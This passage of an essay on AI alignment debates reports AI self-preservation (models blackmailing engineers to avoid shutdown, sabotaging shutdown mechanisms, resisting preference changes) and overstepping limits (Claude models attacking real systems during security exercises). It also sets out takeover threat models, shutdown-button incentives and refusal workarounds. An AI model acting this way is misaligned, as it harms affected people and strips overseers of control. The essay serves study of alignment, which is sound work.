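The method is weak on the question that divides the two views, because it measures only how a model ranks the listed outcomes and can't find a goal that nobody thought to list. A model that cared most about some strange pattern would still give an answer when asked to choose between a parrot and a sum of money.

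### Characters from fiction

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, sometimes changes behaviour unrelated to those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. A switch to a malicious character would explain this, because someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably unpleasant in other ways too. A peculiar urge to put flaws in software wouldn't explain the answers to unrelated questions.

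Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that the broader behaviour depends on what is already in the model. Narrow fine-tuning affected answers to some questions much more than others. Using the model's internal activity as it read each question before this fine-tuning, they could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked even with activity from the original pre-trained model, before it was turned into an assistant. The result suggests that narrow training strengthens something the model learned earlier, though it doesn't prove that that thing is a character.

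If so, learning from human text also has a downside. The text contains villains as well as helpers, and a small amount of training can apparently move a model from acting like a helper towards acting like a villain. Turner said that value is fragile only relative to a particular kind of change. Here behaviour was fragile to a change in the training data, and the resulting character was recognisable.

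Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a similar explanation for one of the best-known failures of current models. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the company's training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with access to tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be likely to act.

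Two results support this. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training the underlying model first on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

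The researchers also compared several kinds of example conversation. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
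| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, so they looked very little like the tests. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its principles more closely, the rate was 19%. These results give some support to people who expect near misses, because a model that already has the concept of acting ethically could learn from conversations about other people's conduct and apply the lesson to its own. That is hard to explain if training only adjusts a balance of unrelated drives.

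Other results in the same work are less encouraging. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models hadn't fully adopted the character.

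The improvements from the documents persisted and even grew during further training by reward. Ngo worried that continued training might replace good goals without changing behaviour. This result is only weak evidence about this concern, because the further training was also meant to make the model harmless, and the researchers could measure only the model's behaviour.

Success of this kind isn't typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports the far-miss claim that developers have little control over what they instil. But it doesn't show that the miss is wide, because a model that failed to learn a better character in some context might fall back on an ordinary human-like one.

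Fixes for specific failures seem to generalize better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure all ten problems, so these couldn't include a goal that nobody has thought of.

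### Too much weight on the task

Most of these experiments used games, questionnaires or invented scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions described the environment as simulated, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet.

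Anthropic identified two recurring faults. The models were reckless, continuing the exercise even when this could do harm, and their reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing around them was real. When Anthropic reran the most serious case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model was more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another case the model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued the attack.

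Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The failure is closer to Mickey's enchanted broom than to a squiggle maximizer, because the model gave too much weight to finishing the job and too little to the damage. People, too, talk themselves into believing that what they are doing is harmless, so this is probably the best real example of a human-like motive with the wrong weights. It is hardly reassuring, since the harm was real and Anthropic's tests before release had not turned up anything this serious.

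The assessment also shows how hard it is to tell what a model is trying to do. In July the company reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that this claim about the models' beliefs was too strong to base on what they wrote. Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from their written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

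### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

Before the 2026 studies, Carlsmith found that most known misbehaviour fell into a few recognisable patterns. Models deceived people or resisted shutdown to protect goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, to finish a task, or because they had slipped into another persona. Some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a goal that seemed truly strange, though he warned that this could change quickly. The 2026 studies fit his account fairly well.

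He still thinks models' motives may well be strange, and some of the reasoning they wrote during tests for scheming struck him as creepy. But he would judge how alien a system is by its overall behaviour, not its internal machinery, since human behaviour also comes from tangled circuits.

Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment often treat incidents such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He is right that a lack of incidents should count as evidence, but it can count for much less than an incident would. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the far-miss view. They think researchers had a 30% chance of catching a model pursuing a clearly alien goal by now if the view is right, and a 5% chance if it's wrong. Catching one would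 raise their confidence to 96%, while not catching one should lower it only to about 75%.

How far it should fall depends on how likely an alien goal was to be noticeable in a system with limited abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance low, since they expect the worst divergence to come when an AI gains options that no previous system had. Watching the assistant that learned to value reassurance, for however long, would not have revealed the coming disaster while it stayed within its training range. For the same reason, failures that look human today don't rule out a far miss later.

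Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on inner misalignment, was impressed by current models but remained very worried about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average human, and said he would probably pick Claude.

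The objection is weaker if it treats all current systems as equally limited. Models have moved from answering questions to working for hours with tools, and Carlsmith thinks their good behaviour has carried over fairly well to at least somewhat new situations. Each time developers widen a model's options and no foreign goal appears, the far-miss view should seem slightly less likely. But none of these steps has given models anything close to the power to take over the world, and the security incidents show that known faults can become much more serious as models' options widen.

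Good behaviour would also be weaker evidence if models behaved well only because they detected that they were being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats tests as stand-ins for situations developers can't try, and notes that models are getting better at recognising tests. In one study, OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often tried to work out what a test was about respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. So tests still reveal something about how current models behave outside them, but they would reveal much less about a model that was waiting for an opportunity it had never had.

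### Results that should change minds

The strongest evidence for the far-miss view would be a model that kept pursuing an outcome no human would want, at the expense of its task and with no encouragement from its prompt. To rule out role-play, researchers would need to see the same pursuit when they changed the model's name, language and persona. The behavior needn't be dangerous. If a language model reliably neglected its work to produce some meaningless pattern, as the game-playing agent neglected chests for pictures of keys, that would be much better evidence than another model resorting to blackmail in a scenario built around blackmail.

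Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank outcomes that people had listed. A more direct test would be to search for the description that a model ranks highest of all, much as others have searched for the image that a vision network scores as most facelike. If the top results described good lives, that would support the near-miss view. Gibberish would be harder to interpret, because the model might have an alien goal, or the search might only have found a string of words that causes the model to make an error.

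The most persuasive result on the other side would be good behaviour that survived a large increase in a model's abilities and options without new training for the new situations. The behaviour would have to hold when the model had good reason to think nobody was checking, and researchers would want evidence from its internal activity that the same concern for people was at work in both settings. The advice experiment is a modest step in this direction because its tests were so different from its training. Repeating it on several generations of models, while keeping the tests secret from the people designing the training, would show whether the effect shrinks as models get stronger.

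Someone can consistently hold that no result from a weaker system could be reassuring, but then they can't count that system's failures as support. The mazes, the blackmail and the break-ins would only illustrate a conclusion they had reached for other reasons.

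## Whether safety depends on the AI's long-term goals being right

Searching for the outcome a model ranks highest would show what kind of world it might build if nobody could stop it. In both the near-miss and far-miss arguments, an AI's safety depends on what that world would be like. People rarely judge one another this way. A bank can trust a cashier who doesn't steal, even if the cashier's idea of a perfect universe would horrify the customers.

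Carlsmith makes a similar point against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in his 2025 essay on AI motivations. He argues that even if value is fragile and current methods produce strange motives, this shows only that those methods can't produce an AI that people should allow to optimize the future without limit. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks they could do so even with much larger flaws in their motives.

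### Sovereign and corrigible AI

In MIRI's edition of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment. One is to build a sovereign AI, which wants exactly what humanity would want after enough reflection. People could safely let it shape every galaxy it could reach, even if it ignored anyone who tried to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which "doesn't want exactly what we want, and yet somehow fails to kill us." Yudkowsky warns that people who blur the two approaches together confuse themselves about how hard alignment is.

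Yudkowsky thinks neither approach will work. In his view, human values are too complicated and strange to teach to an AI on the first try. He finds corrigibility less hopeless, but thinks it conflicts with an AI's incentives to gain power and stay switched on, which almost any goal would create.

"Corrigible" has more than one meaning. Yudkowsky's description covers any powerful AI that is safe despite having imperfect values. Many people use the word more narrowly for an AI that lets people shut it down or change its values. Carlsmith points out that an AI could be safe without allowing this, since humans resist death and brainwashing but aren't currently trying to kill everyone. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* uses the word very broadly, for AI systems that help him find and correct his mistakes, stay informed, and keep control of his resources. None of these meanings requires complete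 obedience, since an AI could refuse to help with an atrocity and still let its owners retrain it.

Getting a sovereign AI's goals exactly right wouldn't prevent an easy takeover, since the AI could still expect to run the future better than people would. Carlsmith adds that the usual argument predicts a takeover even if the AI also has the highest human standards of honesty and decency, because if it has enough ways to take over, at least one will probably meet those standards. He wants to avoid a takeover altogether, even one that would turn out well because the AI's goals are perfect. He isn't convinced that even a perfectly benevolent AI dictator would be an ideal result.

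He acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend trying to build a sovereign AI now. As he understands them, they agree that corrigible AI is the better aim but expect the attempt to fail and produce an AI dictator by accident.

### Refusing an action

Carlsmith's alternative relies on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. Suppose that telling one lie today would save an AI from telling five lies next week. An AI that wanted to minimize its lies would tell today's lie, but an AI that refuses to lie would not, because it considers only whether its next action is a lie.

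Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way. Such an AI shuts down when told to, even though this prevents it from following later instructions. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

Deontological moral theories centre on rules for action. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that deontology looks attractive as a basis for AI behaviour partly because it is popular and relatively easy to implement. Carlsmith only needs an AI to refuse to do things like resist shutdown or take over the world, not to have a complete human moral code.

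This would be easier if AIs had no long-term goals, and Carlsmith thinks many useful AIs wouldn't need them. But he accepts that people will want some AIs to work persistently toward distant results, such as making money over the next ten years. An AI might do this only because the instruction requires it, much as a virtuous person might work hard to save a child because virtue requires it. Gaining power would still help with the ten-year plan, so the AI would need some motive strong enough to outweigh the temptation to seek it.

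Carlsmith considers how much an AI wants power, how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the act of taking over. These fit into the earlier comparison in which a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, leaving humans in charge is worth h, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Let a failed attempt cost the AI f, and let c measure its aversion to making the attempt at all. The attempt is then worth making if

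p − (1 − p)f − c > h.

A squiggle maximizer with an h of 0.01, a 60% chance of success and an f of 0.5 will leave people alone if c is at least 0.39. If success were certain, c would have to be at least 0.99. The AI's favourite world is still worthless, but any aversion above the threshold will stop the AI from trying to create it.

An infinitely strong aversion would cause other problems. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might spend all its effort reducing the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. Carlsmith therefore thinks the aversion should be finite. Developers would have to make it strong enough to outweigh the temptation but not so strong that the AI becomes useless, which is still a wider target than a single correct value.

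### Honesty, schmonesty and cats

To show how an AI could be safe with a slightly alien concept, Carlsmith imagines two AIs that differ in only one way. One cares about honesty and refuses to lie even when lying would gain it power, which is part of what makes it safe. The other cares about "schmonesty", which led it to behave honestly throughout training, without pretence, but diverges from honesty in some other cases.

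The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous. Schmonesty might forbid rounding a number or allow a fib about a surprise party. An AI with that concept would sometimes behave oddly, but it could still refuse to deceive its developers about something important. It becomes dangerous if schmonesty permits a lie in a case where honesty would have kept the AI from doing harm.

People's concepts of honesty differ too. Carlsmith imagines Bob and Sally, who care a lot about honesty and agree about almost all ordinary cases but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical ones. Someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation should be a little less sure of Bob, but shouldn't assume that he will lie.

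The example simply assumes that the honest AI won't look for technically honest ways to take over, or build another AI to lie on its behalf. Carlsmith admits that this might be hard to achieve, but argues that if developers managed it, swapping honesty for a nearby alien concept wouldn't necessarily undo their work.

He explains why refusals might tolerate such errors by comparing two tasks, recognizing an unfamiliar cat and producing the most cat-like image possible. Suppose a network mistakes one in every 10,000 catless images for a cat. It has about a 95% chance of classifying 500 catless photographs all correctly. But a search for the highest-scoring image among a billion catless ones would include about 100,000 that the network mistakes for cats. So the network can reliably sort ordinary pictures and still give its highest score to something that looks nothing like a cat.

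Carlsmith thinks refusing a bad action is more like sorting pictures than searching for the best one. An honest person checks that a remark isn't a lie, then thinks about whether it is useful or kind. They don't look for the most honest remark anyone could make.

Even an AI that did look for the most schmonest action might do nothing worse than add long qualifications to every answer. A slightly wrong long-term goal is more dangerous because power helps an AI achieve almost any such goal. Carlsmith sees no similar reason why choosing the action that best displays some quality should lead to a takeover.

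### The fragility of corrigibility

Carlsmith uses this contrast to separate the fragility of value from the fragility of corrigibility. Corrigibility would be fragile if a slight change in what makes an advanced AI corrigible probably led to a catastrophic grab for power, even if the change made no difference in training. He considers the claim that corrigibility is fragile more important than the claim that value is, but he hasn't seen anyone make a similar argument for it.

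This is the basis of his charge that the 2025 book assumes an AI's motives must be exactly right. For strange motives to cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to actually encounter a chance to gain power, and its strange behaviour would have to be an attempt to take that chance. An AI that responded by writing nonsense would have failed to follow its instructions but would endanger nobody.

A corrigible AI might even help correct flaws in its own corrigibility. One of Carlsmith's readers argues that an AI with roughly the right goal of empowering the people it serves might try to change itself to serve them better. The reader credits this idea to Christiano, who calls it a "basin of corrigibility". A near-miss sovereign AI would not try to correct its goals, because it would see nothing wrong with them by its own standards.

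But an AI that accepts changes might also accept one that makes it less corrigible, and it might then resist anyone who tried to reverse the change. If each new version had a 1% chance of losing its corrigibility for good, the chance that it would survive a hundred versions is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

It matters whether people can find and repair errors faster than new ones appear. The "basin of attraction" around corrigibility gives some reason to hope that an AI would help them do this, but only if the AI starts out corrigible enough.

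### Ways around a refusal

The best-known objection to relying on refusals is that a capable planner will find a way around them. If an AI refuses to lie but still has a strong reason to take over, it will look for a way to take over without lying. If its developers also make it refuse to copy itself to other computers, it will look for a plan that avoids both. People in the field call this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbour".

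This objection undermines the comparison with cats. The AI may only be sorting plans into those it will consider and those it won't, but it then searches the acceptable plans for the one that best achieves its goal. If it wrongly accepts a few takeover plans, it may well pick one of them because they work so well.

Suppose that an AI's refusals fail to catch one takeover plan in a thousand, and that the failures are independent. If the AI has n such plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

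1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is about 1% with ten plans and more than 99.99% with ten thousand, so the same small flaw that is tolerable in an AI with few options is disastrous in one with many. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they might not be. An AI that understood why people object to takeovers could reject all ten thousand plans for the same reason, whereas one that had memorized a list of forbidden acts would keep finding plans the list didn't cover.

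Carlsmith accepts that the problem is real, but he thinks the most worrying forms of misbehaviour may be fairly easy to identify in advance, and that developers might be able to tell an AI to behave corrigibly instead of listing every forbidden act. He also suggests that the source of the AI's ambition matters. If an AI wants money for its own sake and honesty is merely a constraint, an error in its idea of honesty leaves its desire for money as strong as before. If it makes money only because it is following instructions, an error in its idea of following instructions might weaken both its restraint and its pursuit of money, making it less useful but not necessarily more dangerous.

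Refusals could also fail if an AI's concept of lying depended on a picture of the world that it had since replaced. The AI might also build a successor that lacks its scruples. Carlsmith counts this as another form of misbehaviour, so an AI with a sufficiently general aversion to misbehaviour would refuse to do it.

Several of these replies depend on the AI having learned a general aversion, and some of Carlsmith's readers doubt that it would. One argues that people follow moral rules largely because they care about their self-image and want to approve of their own conduct. This reader expects AI training to mostly direct an AI's planning toward results in the world. Refusals would then be an outer layer around that planning, or just a belief that certain thoughts are forbidden. While working on a task, the AI might treat an order to stop as another obstacle.

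The reader would prefer the AI's main goal to be empowering the people it serves, so that its planning supports human control. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has developed such a proposal, called Corrigibility as Singular Target. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms defends it as the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control, while Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that it would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough try.

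This approach reduces the conflict between the AI's goal and its restraint, but it may give up some of the tolerance for error that Carlsmith hoped to gain. If the AI treats "keep people empowered" as an outcome to maximize, a slightly wrong idea of empowerment could lead it to create a world where people are empowered only in some useless technical sense. Carlsmith says a long-term desire to keep humans empowered could in principle restrain an AI, but he calls relying on one "a dicey game to play."

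### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect correction to fail

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a direct reply to Carlsmith's essay, though Carlsmith thanks Soares for extensive discussion. They address the subject in a footnote on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, on the page about whether AIs would care a little about people. They write that getting every value-laden concept right matters much less than making an AI willing to let people fix their mistakes. So Carlsmith is wrong if he means that they think only perfect values could make an AI safe. But they also write that making an AI willing to do this requires "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", which looks hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable.

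*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another page on the site, explains why. If someone offered you a pill that would make you enjoy murder, you would refuse it because you would judge it by your current values, even though you would have no objection to murder after taking it. An AI would likewise judge a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and would usually find that the change made those goals less likely to be achieved.

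They also think the skills people want in an AI work against corrigibility. Solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard can be one of those obstacles. Training might produce only a rough stand-in for corrigibility that works in tests but fails in a smarter AI. Yudkowsky's 2022 list compares the task to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn this exception in training, but the exception would probably break on very different problems.

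The comparison is not entirely fair, because 555 is the wrong answer whatever anyone wants, whereas an AI that values obeying a shutdown order makes no mistake by shutting down. But an AI that won't break the law will sometimes make less money than one that will, so training that rewards profit and fails to punish lawbreaking could make the AI more willing to break the law. Carlsmith accepts this more ordinary version of the objection.

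MIRI's attempts to describe a corrigible agent mathematically also contributed to its pessimism. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the book's website that *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints, explains a simple version of the problem. An AI has one utility function, U₁, for following a user's instructions and another, U₂, for shutting down cleanly. Pressing a button is supposed to switch the AI from U₁ to U₂. But while the AI maximizes U₁, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button or to delete the code that makes the button work.

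An obvious repair is to give the AI a combined function,

V = U₁ if nobody presses the button, and U₂ if somebody does.

The AI will now preserve the code, but it may care too much about whether anyone presses the button. If it expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it gains 4 by keeping people away from the button. Its designers could rescale the functions so that it expects 10 points either way. But if a setback then reduced the value of carrying on to 7, the AI would gain 3 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

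MIRI held workshops on problems like this, and the mathematicians who attended didn't find a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares say the workshops didn't exhaust the possibilities, and that far more effort has gone into string theory. They still think trouble in such a simple model suggests worse trouble in a real AI. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* mentions a sentence in a draft of the website that gave the intuitions from this work as the real reason for their particularly strong confidence.

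Carlsmith thinks corrigibility research has focused too narrowly on agents that maximize one consistent utility function over time. An AI that refuses certain actions may not fit that description. Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will fit it, because inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at every moment even if they change over time. He adds that any losses from inconsistency might be too small to matter much, since charisma and energy seem to do more for someone's success than immunity to strange sequences of bets.

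Readers of the reprinted page had a similar argument. One defended the standard theory of rational choice as the best available, and compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful despite its flaws. Another replied that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a simple rule for when humans and language models will depart from utility maximization, which they routinely do. MIRI's failed attempts are good evidence that it is hard to make a pure maximizer corrigible. They are weaker evidence about a network that has learned to refuse, unless becoming more capable also makes the network more like a maximizer.

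Experiments on current models don't settle the question. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, which Yudkowsky and Soares say informed people had expected since the 2000s. One reader objected that later research found models of about the same ability that didn't resist, so intelligence alone can't explain the behavior. The reader also cited Neel Nanda's finding that models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests by Palisade Research were basically confused about their instructions. A Palisade researcher replied that confusion didn't fully explain why some models sabotaged the mechanism even after many explicit instructions about which order took priority.

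*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* observes that Anthropic describes in ordinary language how it wants Claude to defer to people, instead of waiting for a mathematical solution. The critic would like such a solution but doesn't think the field is on track to find one. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay, is one of the constitution's authors.

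### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown that AIs will keep turning down chances to gain power. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from AIs that are smarter than people and have strange, poorly understood drives. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work, but he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it.

Strange motives are dangerous partly because they make an AI's behavior harder to predict. Developers who knew that an AI cared about honesty would have some idea how it would behave in a new situation. If it cared about schmonesty, they might not discover how schmonesty differed from honesty until the AI told a lie that mattered. Carlsmith says that an AI able to destroy the world would need to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

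Strange motives could also lead an AI to fake its refusals until it had a real opportunity to take over. The honesty example excludes this possibility by assumption. Carlsmith is very worried about it in practice, and he prefers that AIs have no long-term goals beyond those they need to follow instructions safely.

He places most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability. If these follow instructions about as reliably as current models do, he thinks they could do a great deal of useful alignment research, even if a few copies sometimes misbehaved. He wants that research to give people an alternative to building a superintelligence with motives they don't understand.
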